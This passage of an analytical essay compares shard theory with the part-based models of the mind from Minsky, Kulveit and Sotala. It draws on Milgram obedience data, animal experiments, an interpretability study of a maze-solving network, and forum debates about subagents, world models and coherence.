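| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the participant to continue | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
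| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

These counts come from *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which pooled the 21 variations in which obeying meant reaching 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed. Eight features of the situation each had a reliable independent effect, including the experimenter's distance from the participant and the participant's closeness to the learner. Moving the study from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport was not one of the eight, although only 47.5% obeyed there.

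The pattern fits the idea that obedience and concern for the victim each gain strength when their usual triggers are present, but it also fits any other theory in which situations affect behavior. Even *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists have presented such experiments, accepts that Milgram demonstrated situational influence. It objects that he and others turned this finding into a judgment of human nature. To support shard theory in particular, a researcher would have to show that people with different reinforcement histories obey to different degrees.

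### Predictions and the pigeons

When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner answered that the best way to refute shard theory is to disprove one of its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. Shards depend so heavily on a person's past that the theory allows a wide range of values.

Shard theory's proponents think it rules out some claims about how people develop, such as their invented example that people become timid around sunflowers. Nothing in a normal life would reinforce that timidity, so the theory implies that the claim is false. One reader wasn't convinced, and suggested that sunflowers might remind people of nature and other calm places. The exchange shows how easily someone can invent a suitable reinforcement history when there is no record of the real one.

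Pope and Turner also admit that one result doesn't fit their suspicion that many human biases are by-products of learning. The sunk-cost fallacy, which is sticking with an option because of what one has already put into it, seemed a good candidate. Some psychologists trace it to a cultural rule against waste that adults apply too widely. But in one experiment, pigeons, which have no such rule, showed the bias too.

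The result is less damaging if pigeons can learn the bias in another way. In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) gave pigeons experience with options that required less and more work, then let them choose. As their title indicates, they attribute the fallacy to the birds' experience that more work brings more food. Shard theory needs this kind of cause, though they call their experiment a preliminary test.

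### The dispute over innate values

The assumption about the cortex has drawn the most criticism. *The heritability of human values*, an October 2022 critique by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Political attitudes and many other traits are partly heritable, and the critic thought the theory implied that genes should matter less as people grow up and learn.

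Shard theory's proponents replied that the theory is about how genes influence values, and allows that influence to be large. Genes can vary the reward circuits, so that one child finds sugar more rewarding than another and grows up fonder of sweets. They argued that breeders could hardly have domesticated foxes if every fox had the same reward circuits. The influence can also increase with age, much as an artificial agent's behaviour is random at first and reflects its reward function more and more as training continues.

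In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that by default he expects about half the variation in any trait to be genetic. Filan asked how a preference for sugar or smiles could make someone religious. Pope granted that this was one of the harder cases and suggested that genes might make the feeling of awe more rewarding for some people than for others. Filan pointed out that if people learn awe, each brain may store it in a different place. Pope answered that an inborn circuit could detect a general pattern of activity, or whatever tends to accompany the feeling.

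Behaviour that appears before any reinforcement is more of a problem for shard theory. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths until the rats avoided the sprayer. They then injected the rats with a compound that imitates extreme salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experience of it had been unpleasant. Many female mammals avoid or even kill infants of their species, but start grooming and caring for their own as soon as they give birth. Shard theory's proponents conceded that hard-wired mechanisms predict these two cases better than a pure version of the theory does.

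On AXRP, Pope adopted the researcher Steve Byrnes's explanation of the rats. Genes supply a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, and as it learns, it becomes linked to what the rat knows about where salt is. When the body runs short of salt, another inborn circuit makes anything linked to the first one attractive. A rat would probably die if it had to find the cure by trial and error.

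Commenters on Turner's essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* proposed similar mechanisms. One gave the example of a newly hatched chick, which follows any large object that moves nearby, normally a parent. This crude detector only has to work until the chick has learned to recognise its parents, but until then the chick can become attached to a human or a glider instead. Another commenter, evidently Kulveit, argued that evolution had built bodily control systems with their own goals long before the cortex existed, and connected the cortex to them through sensations from inside the body. Turner thought this argument was reasonable but limited, and asked for evidence that genes can reliably locate abstract concepts.

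Pope's explanation of the rats makes the theory more believable but weakens Turner's original claim. If an inborn circuit can become linked to a learned concept through something that usually accompanies that concept, the concept is not wholly inaccessible to the genes. A rough indicator and a fairly normal upbringing are enough to form the link. We don't know how many human values depend on such links, but Turner's 3% looks too low if salt and parental care are typical cases.

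### From human values to AI

Pope and Turner care about how human values form because they want to build AI systems with good values, and humans are the only known general intelligences that reliably develop human-compatible ones. Pope compares the task to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours exactly, but a copy painted by hand may also reproduce the texture and smell, which the photographer never thought to record. Similarly, an AI that acquires values roughly as humans do might pick up aspects of human values that nobody knows how to specify. One reader objected that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same societies as everyone else, so values must depend heavily on inborn rewards that nobody yet understands.

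Artificial networks also avoid the difficulty with the sunflowers, because researchers know exactly what reinforcement a network received. Turner supervised one such study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), and cites it as evidence that a single network can contain several situational shards. The study examined a network of 3.5 million parameters that earlier researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

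The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They tried to predict its choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team controlled for the number of steps, as if the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was visually close.

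They then looked inside the network and found that, about halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers. In eleven of these, the high values followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced those eleven grids with the ones the network had produced in a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the cheese had been somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it had been in the same place. Raising a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network towards a location the researchers chose. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other circuits track it too.

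Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to locate a goal inside a network of this kind. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement can produce a situation-dependent pull towards an object. They are weaker evidence for several shards, because the team found circuits only for the cheese and inferred the corner's pull from behaviour. A single calculation that weighs the cheese against the corner by distance could produce similar choices. The experiments also didn't test whether such a network forms plans that its shards could bid for, as the baby's juice-shard does.

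## Where Sotala and the other accounts agree and differ

In a September 2022 comment, Sotala called shard theory one of the most promising approaches to human values he had seen on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place. He added that he was probably biased, because it resembled his own work. He named two similarities. Both accounts describe parts that make competing bids, whose strength varies with the circumstances, and both hold that people learn their values and their world model together.

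Other readers recognised the bids from neuroscience, and one described the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Each small region of its pallium, the forerunner of our cerebral cortex, handles one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and signals how valuable that behaviour currently looks. The basal ganglia then pick the strongest bid, much as in the model Sotala took from Redgrave. The reader took this match as independent support for shard theory, but it supports Sotala's version more directly, since the lamprey's brain regions bid for actions, while shards bid for plans.

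A later reviewer, evidently Kulveit, was more critical of the overlap. He thought most of shard theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original, because writers on predictive processing and multi-agent minds had already made them. He found the new claims, such as the one that human values are inaccessible to the genome, mostly confused. He also complained that the new vocabulary made older research harder to find, and that people on the forum get more credit for renaming an idea than for pointing to existing work on it. But he credited the theory with getting some people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values.

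Kulveit had a stake in the complaint, since his own 2018 essay is part of the neglected literature. The complaint is fair about bidding and context, but less fair about the juice example, which traces step by step how a crude reward could produce a concern for something other than reward. None of the three older accounts explains in as much detail where a particular value comes from.

### Are the parts agents?

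Pope and Turner said that shards are not full subagents. A reader asked whether this still held for a complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for making money on the stock market. Turner replied that he had mainly wanted to stop readers from imagining homunculi, or little people in the head. Minsky has the same worry about the man in the chess machine.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who was not part of the shard theory team, distinguished shards from subagents more sharply in December 2022. In the subagent models he had in mind, each part is a fairly rational agent that maximises its own utility function. Shards need not be rational, and some may be inactive except in a few situations. By default they also don't plan. They influence a planner, using whatever methods have previously led to plans they favour. If recalling the taste of juice has tended to result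 in plans for drinking juice, reinforcement will teach the juice-shard to bring up that memory at suitable moments. If nothing has ever drawn the planner's attention to a nearby juice pouch, the shard is no more likely to try doing so than to try any other random action.

Sotala answered that most of his subagents were probably inactive most of the time too. His habitual subagents also carry out reinforced strategies without planning. The learned rules in his essay on thought selection are very similar to a juice-shard that has learned when to recall juice.

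Chan agreed that the two accounts had a lot in common and said he should have reviewed Sotala's essays first. He had relied on formal models from AI safety and on John Wentworth's essay "Why Subagents?". He still found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since "agent" implies at least some pursuit of goals, and he would have classed Sotala's work as closer to shard theory than to the models he was contrasting with shard theory. Sotala said he had drifted towards "subsystems" and "parts" for the same reason, and might have renamed the series if he had thought of something better. He saw one advantage in "subagents", since readers can at least tell from the word that he rejects the picture of a single rational agent.

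Much of this dispute was therefore about the meaning of a word. Shard theory's supporters also differ in how they use "shard". Pope and colleagues allow that some shards in a large network may be clever enough to negotiate with one another, and suggest that this could explain akrasia. Another supporter pictured a trained system as a continuous spread of possible internal agents, with shards as the regions where those agents are densest. The number of shards would then depend on where the observer draws the boundaries, as Sotala acknowledged is true of subagents.

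Apart from differences in terminology, two differences remain, and the first is the planner's role. In Sotala's robot, the planner is one subagent among several and a protector can overrule it, whereas in Chan's summary of shard theory, it is shared machinery that all the shards try to steer.

The other difference is where the parts come from. Chan noted that subagent models often allow for desires that evolution has built in, whereas shards have to form through reinforcement. Sotala's reply did not address this, but his model does rely on inborn settings, since the weight a bid carries partly depends on evolution. He also wrote in a 2025 comment that humans are hardwired to look for a way to stop pain when it is bad enough, however unlikely they are to find one. In shard theory, genes could make pain unpleasant and so shape what a person learns, but the person would have to learn to search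 for relief. The salt-deprived rats suggest that Sotala is right to allow for both inborn and learned desires.

### Do the parts have their own world models?

Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards would not have private world models, which they could consult in relative isolation from the other shards. He said he lacked the evidence to be confident about how advanced shards behave.

A commenter, apparently Sotala, doubted this for two reasons. Therapies such as IFS seem to bring up parts with beliefs that the rest of the person does not fully share. Moods also affect memory, so upset people more easily remember the bad things in their lives. If different moods activate different shards, each shard will tend to come with its own selection of memories.

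The commenter then proposed a mechanism based on work by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy. They suggested in 2016 that many decisions work like the judgements about moving dots, except that the evidence building up to the threshold comes from memory. Someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar might recall how each tasted, how they felt afterwards, and perhaps a grandmother's apple pie. The relevant memories are stored in different places, and only a few can reach the decision circuit at a time, so they arrive in sequence. This would explain why choosing takes time even when both options are familiar.

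The commenter interprets each of these memory networks as both a miniature world model and a shard, or an important part of one. For example, a child's memory that juice tasted sweet when licked predicts what will happen when the child licks juice again. A separate memory of being taught to say "thank you" predicts when adults expect thanks, and contains nothing about juice.

*A Neural Decision Signal during Internal Sampling from Working Memory in Humans* (2024) describes earlier neural evidence for the mechanism, sampling from memory, as scarce. An electrical brain signal builds up while people decide about something they can see. The researchers found a similar signal when people had to use something they were holding in mind, and it varied with how quickly they responded. But working memory covers only a few seconds, so the finding may not apply to a much older memory like the apple pie.

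Studies of preference come closer to the commenter's case. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) analysed choices between pairs of snacks. They found that the value people placed on a snack shifted during a session, and that these shifting values predicted choices better than the values people had stated beforehand. They conclude that people partly construct a value while they deliberate. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* discusses a related finding, that people lean towards options they remember more vividly. Modelling suggests that a single comparison process produces this bias, rather than a mixture of two strategies.

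These results support the idea that a choice depends on which memories come to mind, but they do not show that each memory network is a part with an interest in the outcome. A single decision process that draws on scattered memories would produce the same data, and the work on memory bias slightly favours the single-process account.

Turner and the commenter may also both be right, because they mean different things by a world model. A memory of sweet juice can carry a prediction without a shard being able to use it to plan on its own. The difference matters more in cases like Eric's, where the planner and the protector disagree about how likely a refusal is to end in disaster. If all of Eric's parts used the same predictions, they could disagree only about how bad a disaster would be. An experimenter could test this by asking people how likely a feared outcome is when they are calm and again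 when the fear is active. If their estimates stay the same while their behaviour changes, the parts probably share one world model. If their estimates change with their mood, Sotala's description is the better one, although a single store of memories could also explain the result if mood affects which memories people can access.

### Do the parts become one agent?

The four accounts also differ on how a divided mind changes over time. According to Chan, shard theorists think the more agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will end up in control. For example, a shard for health might steer a person away from a sweet shop. The shard for sweets then stays inactive, gets no further reinforcement, and gradually loses influence.

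Chan gave a toy version of this argument. Suppose each shard has a score, and the mind follows one of them at random, with higher scores making a shard more likely to win. If the health shard scores *a* and the sweets shard scores *b*, the chance of following the sweets shard is

e^b / (e^a + e^b).

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. If repeated success puts the health shard 3 points ahead, the chance falls to about 5%, and with a 5-point lead it is below 1%.

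The toy model does not treat shards as "contextually activated", as shard theory does. It gives the sweets shard one score for all situations, whereas in the theory the score should be much higher in front of a shelf of chocolate. Avoiding the shop stops the shard from growing, but it also gives the brain no chance to learn that the chocolate is not worth having. Sotala said in 2025 that he thought a typical drug addict would eventually change their behaviour if the drug became truly impossible to get, but that the old behaviour might return as soon as the drug was available again. The sweets shard could likewise remain strong while rarely being active. Chan suggested that in artificial networks, training methods that remove unneeded circuits might speed up such a shard's decline.

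One reader wondered why shards would survive, since a real agent ought to outcompete a loose collection of influences. Another answered that there is no separate agent to outcompete them, because systems made of shards do all the planning, evaluating and acting. This reader added that describing the whole more simply would not change what it consists of.

Turner took a position between these two. He thought a wide range of minds made of shards would eventually settle into maximising expected utility, but he considered this a fairly mild claim, since the utility function would be a measure the agent had made for its own use. He thought this function would result from agreements among the shards a person endorses, with each shard bidding according to its own future prospects. He chose the name "shard" partly for this reason, since shards are pieces of a whole.

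A critic asked how the shards would reach such an agreement, and what would happen if one of them had learned a distorted version of human values. Chan found no specific claims in shard theory about how much weight each shard has or how their bids combine. Without a rule for combining bids, it is hard to tell whether the shards would agree or get stuck like the players in Kulveit's prisoner's dilemma. Sotala doesn't assume that a person's subagents converge either, since layers of protectors like Eric's can make a person less coherent over the years.

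Sotala and shard theorists also disagree about reward. Pope and Turner hold that people mostly end up wanting things like juice, not reward itself. Sotala wrote in 2025 that humans do something like maximising reward, and gave the example of an addict who eventually stops looking for an unobtainable drug. This example does not settle the question, because the addict may be pursuing reward or may only be losing a habit that is no longer rewarded. Sotala was more sympathetic to Turner's view in the case of language models, since they receive reward only during training and have none to pursue when in use.

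### Avoiding the sweets aisle

Pope and Turner discuss a shopper who takes a longer route through a supermarket to avoid passing the sweets. They argue that this would make no sense for an agent with fixed preferences about sweets, health and spare time, since it could walk down the aisle and not buy anything. On their account, seeing sweets activates the sweets-shard much more strongly than thinking about them does, and shards capable of planning foresee this and keep the shopper away from them.

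A reader connected the case to a dispute in moral philosophy. Possibilists hold that a person should choose the best course open to them, which here is to take the short route and resist. Actualists hold that a person should take into account what they would actually do, so an actualist shopper may rationally take the detour. The detour therefore counts against an agent whose preferences never change, but not against one that expects its preferences to change in front of the shelf and plans accordingly.

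The other three authors do not discuss this shopper, so what follows reconstructs their readings from their general accounts.

Sotala would probably treat the sight of sweets as a cue for a habit. At the entrance to the shop the cue is absent and the habit's bid is weak, so a goal-directed subagent can win with a bid for the longer route. This is almost the same as Pope and Turner's explanation. But Sotala could also suggest that the shopper has a protector that formed after someone shamed them in childhood for eating sweets. They might then avoid the aisle without knowing why, and keep avoiding it even when buying a present.

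Minsky would see the detour as another indirect method, like the one Work used against Sleep. An agency concerned with health can't switch off the appetite for sugar, but it can influence what the person sees. If the person stayed in the aisle, the agency could instead call up an alarming fantasy about the dentist.

On Kulveit's account, one sub-agent tracks something like hunger and another tracks health or the shopper's standing with others. If the second can model the first, it can predict what will happen near the sweets and act beforehand. The shopper's beliefs about themselves would also matter, because someone who firmly expects to give in can reduce prediction error by giving in. Persuading them that they can walk past should therefore make it easier to do so. The other accounts allow for this effect, but it follows from the basic mechanism only in Kulveit's.

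The table sets the four accounts side by side.

| | Minsky | Kulveit | Sotala | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a part is | A process with no intelligence of its own, or a group of such processes | A subsystem that tries to keep one variable at a target | A subsystem that pushes for some behaviour, by planning or by habit | A set of influences on decisions that grew out of similar past reinforcement |
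| What activates it | Another agent, or a K-line | A gap between the target and the actual value | A cue, often something in consciousness | A context like those in which reinforcement built it |
| Whether it has its own world model | Not if it is a simple agent; unclear for agencies like Work | It works through shared layers of prediction, and may model other parts | To some extent, since parts can draw on different memories and predict different things | Probably no private one, in Turner's view |
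| How conflict is settled | Quarrelling parts weaken the agent above them until a rival takes over; larger agencies may bargain | By competition or bargaining, which can end in deadlock | By weighted bids, of which the strongest usually wins | By bids to a shared planner, with no stated rule for combining them |
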